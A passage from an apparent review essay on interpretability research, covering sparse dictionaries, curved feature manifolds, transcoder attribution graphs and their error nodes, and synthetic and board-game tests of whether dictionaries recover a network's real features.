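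It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from curvature. Half of the ten families, including animals and US cities, have no obvious circular order. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, enough for a circle, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, nearly as high as in an ordinary dictionary. One of the original six-direction groups responded to days, months, years and seasons. SASA may mostly gather related concepts into shared subspaces, which would be useful even if none of them were curved.

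SASA's groups can steer a model. In Mistral-7B, adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6 to 78.7 percent, while vectors from other groups and random vectors never raised it above 8.3 percent. These controls did not include ordinary latents, so the result does not show that groups steer better than ordinary latents do. The total probability also does not show whether steering can select a particular month, which should be the advantage of a ring.

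Other designs have promising but incomplete support. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) presents one for data spread over several manifolds and reports that it uses fewer active latents without increasing the error. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies grouped latents to models that control robots and reports using them to change which object a robot selects. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) show several striking shapes but say that they spent about an hour picking them out. For comparison, they also show the first four latents, one of which has words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other.

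### An explanation for earlier failures

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry accounts for three problems that researchers already knew dictionaries had: retraining gives different latents, changing one latent often steers a model poorly, and automated descriptions of latents can be misleading. These problems could still support the posit, as the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, but only if curved geometry implies them rather than merely allowing them.

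The proposed explanation for unstable latents is that several sets of directions can describe the same manifold equally well. In a grouped dictionary, this equivalence is exact. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* points out that rotating the directions within a group, along with the group's encoder, leaves the group's subspace and the reconstruction unchanged. This leads to a prediction beyond the original problem, that individual directions should vary across training runs while the subspaces they span stay the same.

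Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues report that across dictionaries of different designs, the latents' directions matched poorly but their values on points from a given manifold matched well. This agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it. They note that any dictionary that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so dictionaries should agree about a set of points whether or not the points form a curve. A list of unrelated nouns in the same sentence template would be a useful control.

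The character-counting result suggests the opposite, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into much the same ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes the position of the latents. If they are right, a closed loop with no natural starting point, such as the hues of the color wheel, should give different latents in each training run, while a curve with a definite end should give similar ones. If the latents were equally unstable in both cases, curvature would be a poor explanation of the instability.

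The geometry also implies, more specifically, that steering by a single latent should tend to produce neighboring values, and that moving around the circle should avoid this. On the idealized circle, Monday is at 0 degrees and Wednesday at about 103. Adding Wednesday's direction to a Monday activation gives an arrow at 51 degrees, which is Tuesday, with 1.25 times the normal length. Adding it at twice the strength gives an arrow at 74 degrees, still slightly closer to Tuesday. Neither error should appear for a concept without such a structure. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving step by step between the averages for neighboring values changed Llama's answers smoothly, but small steps in a continuous network usually have smooth effects.

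Poor steering may also have a simpler cause than curvature, such as researchers choosing or using latents badly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and it treats their latents as ordinary linear probes without labels. If single latents can steer well when researchers choose and use them properly, there is less poor steering for curvature to explain.

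SASA provides a fairly direct test of whether latents are hard to describe automatically because each covers only a fragment of a manifold. If so, whole groups should be easier to describe, but they scored lower than ordinary latents. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group holding many related values is hard to sum up in one description, which is plausible but was not part of the original explanation. The counting studies fit the fragment explanation better. T-Tech found that automated labels often missed what the counting latents did, and Gurnee's team could not work it out from examples until they tested the latents on artificial text.

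### What would count against curvature

The posit is best supported where it makes claims about particular features. The counting curve predicted further attention heads, and shifting the model's position along the curve changed where it broke lines. Olah had hinted at the curve's shape in July 2024, when he suspected that networks might bend manifolds through more dimensions than they seem to need, so that apparent noise outside the first few dimensions would help separate nearby values. The ripples that Gurnee's team described the following year, in a study Olah coauthored, fit this description, although Anthropic had already seen hints of them in toy models.

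The evidence that curvature explains reconstruction error is much weaker. Zaher and colleagues found a link between curvature and the constant part of the error, but they had only six layers, too few to separate curvature from other properties that change with depth. Ordinary dictionaries can approximate a curve closely. Curvature could still cause error indirectly, if common manifolds use up the latents that rare features need, but this depends on two exponents that nobody has measured reliably. A grouped dictionary in which each group had as many directions as its feature required would test the indirect explanation. It should find more rare features than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of directions, and leave less error. If it did neither, it would be hard to argue that splitting is what limits dictionaries.

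Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks really are sums of manifolds, and they leave open whether "manifold" is the right word. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves little for an experiment to refute. Olah's continuity test would be a better starting point, because if the seven days were separate features, there would be no reason to expect "midnight on Tuesday" to lie between two of them. The 420 prompts about days that Bhalla's team used already combine each day with a time. Researchers could predict where late Tuesday evening should fall on the circle, then compare the result with a version in which the days have unrelated made-up names.

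## Computation missing from circuit explanations

A dictionary could represent every feature at every layer, curved or straight, without showing how the network computes each layer's features from the previous layer's. Researchers trace those steps with circuit diagrams, which also leave out some of the computation. Some omissions come from reconstruction error, but others occur without any such error, including the omission of how the network selects which earlier words to use.

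### How researchers build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduces the attribution graph, a diagram that traces how a language model arrives at one next token on one prompt. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and usually a feed-forward component, which processes each token's activation separately. The researchers train transcoders to reproduce each feed-forward component's output from a small number of active latents.

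For a given prompt, researchers replace the model's feed-forward components with transcoders and add back the transcoders' errors as fixed vectors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting model behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the errors would be different on any other. Researchers also freeze the attention pattern, meaning how much each head takes from each earlier token, and the scaling factors in the network's normalization steps.

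With these frozen, the effect of one latent on the input of another is linear. If latent $s$ has the value $a_s$, and each unit of it adds $w_{s \to t}$ to the input of latent $t$, the edge between them has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate next tokens and the transcoder error at each layer and token. The input of a latent $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges, and $t$ becomes active if that sum passes a threshold.

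*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains why such a graph needs error nodes. If the transcoders were perfect and the graph included every path, each node's attribution would equal the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes make up the difference, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The network computed the missing part from earlier activations, but the graph doesn't show how, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop at an error node.

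### Removing the error nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already built circuits with error nodes, using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and on its residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The autoencoders missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance.

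One of their tasks was matching a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the model's preference for the right verb, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

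Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. The comparison favors the dictionaries, because one error node is an entire vector and a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing only the error nodes for attention and feed-forward outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which uses a different method to choose the nodes, reports the same pattern.

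Marks and colleagues were not surprised that removing the errors from the residual stream caused damage. Everything that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the residual stream, so removing its errors deletes whatever the dictionary missed, whichever component produced it. The experiment shows that the model uses something in the errors, but not that this is an unknown kind of structure, since the errors would also contain any ordinary feature that a dictionary represented too weakly. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help, as it did with the supposedly pathological errors in GPT-2 small.

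However, the error nodes could not do the task alone. Removing a few of the circuit's most important nodes eliminated the model's performance even when every error node remained.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a related test on an 18-layer research model. They replaced the feed-forward components with transcoders and did not correct the transcoders' errors, so each layer's errors passed to the next. To exclude easy cases, they used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. With their largest dictionary, which had 10 million latents, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of these prompts.

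### Features spread over several layers

One possible reason for these errors is that some features are spread over several layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer captures only part of each. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition.

In the toy network, suppose two successive feed-forward components respond to French text. The first adds $(3, 1, 0)$ to the activation and the second adds $(0, -1, 0)$. Together they add $(3, 0, 0)$, which is the French feature with a strength of 3. A dictionary for the first component would have a latent that mixes French with legal vocabulary. A dictionary for the second would have a latent that subtracts legal vocabulary whenever the text is French, which would be hard to interpret. Each dictionary could still reconstruct its own component's output perfectly.

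A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole feature with one latent. Each latent reads the activation at one layer but has a separate output direction for that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the feed-forward output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the values of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. In the example, a French latent with a value of 3 would have the output directions $(1, 1/3, 0)$ and $(0, -1/3, 0)$. The design cannot capture every spread-out feature, because a latent still reads from only one layer. If part of the evidence for a feature arrives later, the dictionary has to split the feature anyway.

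If cross-layer superposition is common, a cross-layer transcoder should explain more of the computation than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen's team compared the two designs on the 18-layer model, giving each design 10 million latents and scoring it on completeness and replacement. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence that reaches the output from the prompt along paths with no error nodes.

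| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Ameisen and colleagues print these figures beside example graphs, so the figures probably describe single prompts rather than averages. The scores are for a sentence about interviews with patent examiners, and the path lengths are for an analogy between capital cities. But the researchers also evaluated 260 prompts, and switching to a cross-layer transcoder again improved the scores more than any other change they tried.

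The two designs had the same number of latents, but the cross-layer dictionary had about five times as many weights. The 18-layer model has 17 feed-forward components, so a cross-layer latent has nine output directions on average. The researchers found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about as well on others.

### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

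If every node gets 80 percent of its input from nodes other than error nodes, then 80 percent of the influence traced back one step from the output avoids error nodes. After two steps the share is 64 percent, and after four it is 41 percent. If the completeness is $c$ and every path has $L$ steps, the replacement score is about $c^L$. A graph with shorter paths therefore has a higher replacement score even if its transcoders are no more accurate.

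The reported figures fit this formula well:

$$0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40, \qquad 0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$$

The actual scores were 0.37 and 0.61. If completeness had stayed at 0.78 and only the paths had shortened, the formula would give 0.56, so shorter paths account for about four fifths of the predicted rise. This estimate is rough because the path lengths and the scores seem to come from different prompts, and real nodes vary in how much input they get from errors.

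A shorter path can still be an improvement, depending on what the graph leaves out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents at the first layer. If the later latents only repeated the first, the merged graph is easier to read and loses nothing.

Such repetition is reasonable to expect because, in many language models, activations grow in magnitude from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks the relative contribution of anything added early. A network may therefore have to keep adding the same information to preserve it.

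But the per-layer graph for this prompt also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is shorter partly because it leaves out a step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder would then be unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

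Repetition is also different from cross-layer superposition. When several layers add the same feature, a dictionary for any one of them can represent the whole feature. One could tell the two apart by comparing a latent's output directions at different layers. If the layers repeat the feature, the directions should be nearly parallel, and deleting the output at one layer should only weaken the feature. If cross-layer superposition splits the feature into fragments, the directions should differ, and deleting one should leave a mixture such as $(3, 1, 0)$. The researchers report that most latents contribute to more than a few layers, but either explanation would produce that result.

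Interventions provide a more independent test. If cross-layer latents are closer to the network's own units of computation, a model built from them should better predict the effects of changing one. The researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the version with transcoders, then compared the effects. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

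Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the effects about as well as cross-layer transcoders. Their squared error was smaller one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. This is disappointing evidence for the posit, because the cross-layer design made the graphs much simpler but not clearly better at predicting the effects of interventions.

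The graphs do contain causal information. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first latent. But a successful intervention is weaker evidence when it only confirms a direct edge between two latents with attention frozen. The edge was calculated from the same fixed weights, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. The harder test is whether the effect continues along a chain of latents as the graph predicts.

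### Attention, inactive latents and the prompts that graphs do not explain

Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show that an attention head picked out that word because it followed "Aunt".

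The interesting computation also happened in attention when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three latents that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. Their account of how these latents directed attention was partly conjecture.

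These gaps do not lower the completeness or replacement score. The edges are calculated using the frozen attention pattern, so they add up correctly and no error node has to make up a difference. A graph could get a perfect score on both measures and still miss the main step. Uranus's departure from its predicted path was evidence that something was missing, but these gaps leave no such residual.

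Explaining an attention pattern is harder than explaining a latent's input because it depends on two tokens at once. A head compares the activation $x_i$ at the current token with the activation $x_j$ at an earlier one by calculating a score of the form

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices belonging to the head. Writing both activations as sums of latents gives a separate term for every pair, with one latent from each token. If each token has 100 active latents, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms. Several heads may also share the work, so that none of them makes sense alone.

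Researchers have begun to fill this gap. The character-counting study worked out by hand how particular heads compared two curves, and Harish Kamath and others at Anthropic published a method in July 2025 for attributing attention scores to pairs of latents. But freezing attention is convenient, and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) still does it when it applies attribution graphs to models that answer questions from retrieved documents.

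Other gaps occur where the graphs contain error nodes. Ameisen's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They suggest that the transcoder performed poorly because such text is unlike most of its training data.

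Inactive latents can matter too. Claude has latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Claude invents an answer requires knowing why these "can't answer" latents were inactive, but by default the graph contains only active latents. Researchers can find the missing latents by comparing two similar prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an invented name, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

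Some latents are also too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents became more specific as the dictionaries grew, so enlarging a dictionary to reduce its error can make its graphs harder to read. Researchers prune the least influential nodes to keep graphs manageable, and the pruned nodes then count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning kept 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 with a completeness of 0.70.

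Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research summaries, takes this to mean that the graphs are suited to exploration rather than to analyzing prompts in bulk. Ameisen and colleagues say that even their successful explanations cover only part of the computation.

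It is unclear whether coverage has improved since. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the 2025 figures, but they come from different models, and neither score reflects missing attention calculations. Researchers could test this directly by adding those calculations to the graphs for prompts on which the original graphs failed, then asking people who did not build the graphs whether they can now explain the model's answer.

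### Unexplained variance and effects on behavior

The transcoders in *CLT-Forge* miss 20 to 30 percent of the variance, but error nodes supply only about 5 percent of the weighted input in its graphs. The missing variance may matter less than the rest.

The completeness score can understate how much errors matter, because Ameisen and colleagues calculate it from the absolute size of each edge. Suppose two latents contribute 5 and −4 to a node, and an error node contributes 1. The error supplies half of the total of 2, but only one tenth of the input by absolute size. A dictionary whose latents often cancel one another could therefore appear more complete than it is.

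Variance and influence differ for a more basic reason too. If $m$ is some measure of the model's behavior and $e$ is the error, removing a small error changes $m$ by approximately

$$-\nabla m \cdot e$$

where $\nabla m$ is the direction in which a change to the activation would raise $m$ fastest. An error perpendicular to that direction has almost no effect, even if it is large, while a small error along it can have a considerable effect. FVU takes account only of the error's length. Marks and colleagues use the same kind of approximation to choose the nodes in their circuits.

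Braun and colleagues, who compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained to preserve a network's output, give an extreme example, the mostly inert direction that took up 593 latents. A dictionary can lower its squared error by representing variance whether or not the network uses it. A dictionary that left out this direction would have a much higher FVU but would do little harm to the network's predictions on most tokens.

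The opposite case is the word-related component of concepts, with only 6 to 7 percent of their variance, for which swaps succeeded on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. Anthropic published the experiment in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers first calculated, for each layer $\ell$, the average effect of an activation $h_\ell$ on the current and later activations in the final layer:

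$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of token positions $t$ and $t'$. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Changing an activation along the "rugby" direction, for example, tends to make the model more likely to output "rugby" at some point.

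To get a vector for a concept, the researchers asked the model to talk about it, recorded the activation just before the answer and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector with 16 of the word directions and called what was left the remainder. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped either the approximation or the remainder before the model answered.

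The two success rates differ partly because the researchers chose the word directions for their effect on the model's output. They also rescaled every change to the same size. A component with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the remainder is nearly four times as long as that component, and rescaling removed this difference. The experiment therefore shows that the word-related component has much more effect per unit of length, but it does not by itself establish how much each component contributes at its natural size.

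A second experiment is less circular because the concept never appears in the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider before answering 8. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer to 6. Across 90 such prompts, the researchers split a representation of the unspoken concept into a word-related component, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-related component changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant word-related values fixed, so that changes to the remainder could not affect them, the success rate from swapping the remainder fell to 6 percent.

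The rest of the variance is still useful. In another test, the researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who measured only the answers would conclude that the model had lost track of the language, and someone who measured only the continuations would miss the effect of the swap.

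Shi and colleagues found no replication of this work on Claude, but the method does not require a proprietary model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of reading out word directions on an open model, so outside researchers should be able to repeat the comparison between the two components.

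## The alternative that the dictionary framework is wrong

The proposals that dictionaries miss rare, dense, curved or cross-layer structure all assume that the latents a dictionary does find correspond to something in the network. On the rival view, sparse dictionaries do not recover the network's own units at all, so their reconstruction error is not a sign of missing parts.

### What the rival view claims

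The moderate version of the rival view is that a network may well have sparse, linear features, but training a dictionary for low error and few active latents finds the wrong directions (the failed-recovery view). The extreme version is that the network has no such features (the no-units view).

Both go further than Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind did in "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong" (2024). Smith accepts that networks represent some things as linear directions, but doubts that such features account for everything a network does. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that reliably brings its queen out early. Nothing in the program's code represents that aim, and the habit results from many other rules. A dictionary could have a latent for every explicit feature of such a program and still have none for the habit.

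On Smith's view, a dictionary's latents can be correct but incomplete, and a smaller reconstruction error can be real progress. If the failed-recovery view is right, a dictionary could have no reconstruction error and still contain the wrong latents.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is the clearest example of a perfect reconstruction with the wrong units. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) illustrates it with animals and dogs. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. The animal feature has direction $(1, 0)$, the dog feature has direction $(0, 1)$, and each has strength 1 when present. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so the only possible activations are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

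A dictionary with the two true directions needs both latents for a text about a dog, with values that sum to 2. A dictionary with latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ needs only the second, with a value of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the wrong dictionary, just as it was lower with the combined latent for French legal text.

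The latent along $(1, 0)$ is now active for every animal except dogs. Using it to detect animals would miss all the dogs, and switching it off to make the model ignore animals would still leave the model responding to dogs. The Gemma-2-2B latent for words beginning with S had the same fault, since it stayed inactive on "short".

Absorption supports the failed-recovery view, but the example assumes that the network has separate features for animals and dogs, which the activations alone can't establish. If a later layer responds to the first number by itself, "animal" is a unit the network uses. If later layers respond only to the two combinations, the second dictionary describes the network at least as well as the first.

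### Dictionaries tested on known features

Researchers who generate artificial data can check a dictionary's directions against the ones they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four common dictionary designs, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

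When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of activations, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, which keeps exactly the 20 largest values for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent.

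In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 activations to one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Given those feature frequencies, the most common 43 percent of features account for almost 99 percent of all occurrences. The features that TopK missed can therefore explain only one or two of the 29 percentage points of variance it left unexplained. Most of its error must have come from mistakes about features it had found.

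Such mistakes are easy to make when features far outnumber dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add up to a random reading of about 0.45 on any absent feature. Among 3,200 features, a few dozen absent ones will look as strong as a present one. An encoder that picks the largest readings will often pick the wrong latents, even if the dictionary's directions are perfect.

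TopK's success on equally common features shows that the directions existed, which suggests that the training method was at fault rather than the idea of features. But TopK was set to the correct number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 percent to 23.4 percent when researchers raised the number of active latents from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it probably varies from token to token.

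Plascencia's dictionaries failed even more completely to recover the features. He trained 200 of them on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at once and a penalty on the sum of the latent values. None merged a pair of directions by his definition, although theory suggested that nested features, such as dogs within animals, would cause merging. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no dictionary recovered all 256 features, and only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent reached a cosine similarity of 0.95.

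The typical feature's best match had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. A dictionary of 256 random directions would reach about 0.35, so training had moved the latents only part of the way towards the features. Training one group of 20 dictionaries for twice as long made almost no difference, and another 3,300 trained by a faster method also produced no full recoveries.

However, these dictionaries were hardly sparse. On average, at least 75 latents were active at once, counting even tiny values, and 64 suitable directions are enough to reproduce any activation in 64 dimensions. The strongest penalty would have reduced a latent with the right direction by only 0.01, while the features' strengths were between 1 and 2. Plascencia's result is a good reason not to trust reconstruction alone, but it is much weaker evidence about dictionaries with an L0 of 100 in a space of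 2,304 dimensions.

Neither synthetic study can support the no-units view, because both put sparse, linear features into the data.

### Chess and Othello

Models trained on board games are closer to real networks, and researchers can still check their results against the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small language models that had learned chess or Othello only from lists of moves. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, which it could hardly do without keeping track of the board. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, it might represent 768 facts of the form "a white knight is on f3".

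The researchers scored dictionaries in two ways. For coverage, they found the single latent that best detected each fact and averaged these latents' F1 scores. F1 combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). For board reconstruction, they let many latents contribute to each fact, as long as each had a precision of at least 95 percent.

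| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best dictionary | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best dictionary for a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 32 percent would score 0.48. For example, it might activate for a knight on f3 only in certain openings. The much higher reconstruction scores suggest that the dictionaries contain most of the information about the board but divide it among latents that each cover only some cases.

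The linear probes show that the facts lie along directions in the activations, as the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis requires. The dictionaries mostly failed to isolate those directions, as the failed-recovery view predicts. But the results from the random network are evidence against the view that dictionaries find nothing real. If latents were purely a product of dictionary training, they should have described the board about as well for the random network as for the trained one, and they described it less well.

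Low coverage may also result partly from the list of facts. The latents typically tracked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was white or black. To make the two descriptions agree, Karvonen's group had to use only activations from just before White's move. Other facts on the list may differ from the network's own units in unnoticed ways.

### Dictionaries with random parts

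Nobody has a list of the correct features for an ordinary language model, so researchers evaluate dictionaries with indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether those tests could distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

In one control they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder. In a third they trained both, but kept every decoder direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing the latents can change one of the model's answers without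 changing related ones, for example making it place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

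Automated interpretability tests how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. The dictionaries kept near their random start scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent close to a random direction is therefore almost as likely to have a good description as a fully trained one, so a good description has a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the terms used for Neptune.

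However, a latent that must stay "close to a random direction" can still move substantially. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point in any direction perpendicular to the start. If that component pointed entirely along a real feature, the latent would have a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The latent would then detect the feature well despite being a poor copy of it. When Korznikov's group raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31, concept detection fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. This movement may therefore explain some of the scores, but probably not all of them.

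Each of the other two controls fixes one half of the dictionary and trains the other. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. A control with both halves fixed would show more clearly how high a score dictionary size alone can produce. The gaps in the table are also proportionally larger when scores are measured against guessing. In concept detection, the dictionary kept near its random start beat guessing by only about 72 percent as much as the trained dictionary did. Across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better causal editing in 20.

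Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a conclusion against the dictionaries themselves. That seems right, because the experiments make good test scores much weaker evidence that latents are real units but don't show that the latents are wrong.

Agreement between training runs is a separate test, and its results vary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited computing power, reconstruction can appear to have converged while latent directions from different random starts are barely more alike than random directions. In the stitching experiments on GPT-2 small, nearly all latents had a close match in a second dictionary. Anyone who claims that latents are inherently unstable has to explain this difference.

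### A test of control in an astronomy model

Low reconstruction error might still indicate which dictionaries give researchers control over a network. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested this on AION-1, a network trained on galaxy images and catalog data. One of its inputs is a mask marking where software has detected an object. When Kendiukhov moved the mask by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness fell by a median of 79 percent.

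He then tried to undo the damage by adding a vector to the activations at one layer. The simplest such vector, called the difference-in-means, is the average activation with the correct mask minus the average with the displaced mask. He preregistered the question of whether a vector built from a dictionary's most mask-sensitive latents would do better than this one. He trained 15 dictionaries with different widths, sparsity levels and random starts, and gave every vector the same length.

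| Source of the vector | Share of the lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| Dictionaries, median of 15 | 52.2% |
| Dictionaries, lowest and highest | 26.0% and 74.7% |
| Difference-in-means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than difference-in-means, which needs only a subtraction. Changing only the random start lowered one dictionary's result from 63.9 to 45.5 percent, so a study that tested a single dictionary could have supported either conclusion.

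Reconstruction error did not identify which dictionaries gave good control. The dictionary with the lowest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), 0.023, restored 53.5 percent of the brightness, while the one that restored the most had an FVU of 0.067 and only about a tenth of its latents alive. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, had an FVU of 0.242 with 32 components, more than seven times that of a comparable dictionary, yet it gave better control than nearly all the dictionaries. The registered question did not include these comparisons.

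All 15 dictionaries beat a random direction, so their latents carried relevant information. The test also covered only one effect in one layer, and Kendiukhov already knew what he wanted to control, which favors methods that start from labeled examples.

### Practical results and the replies to them

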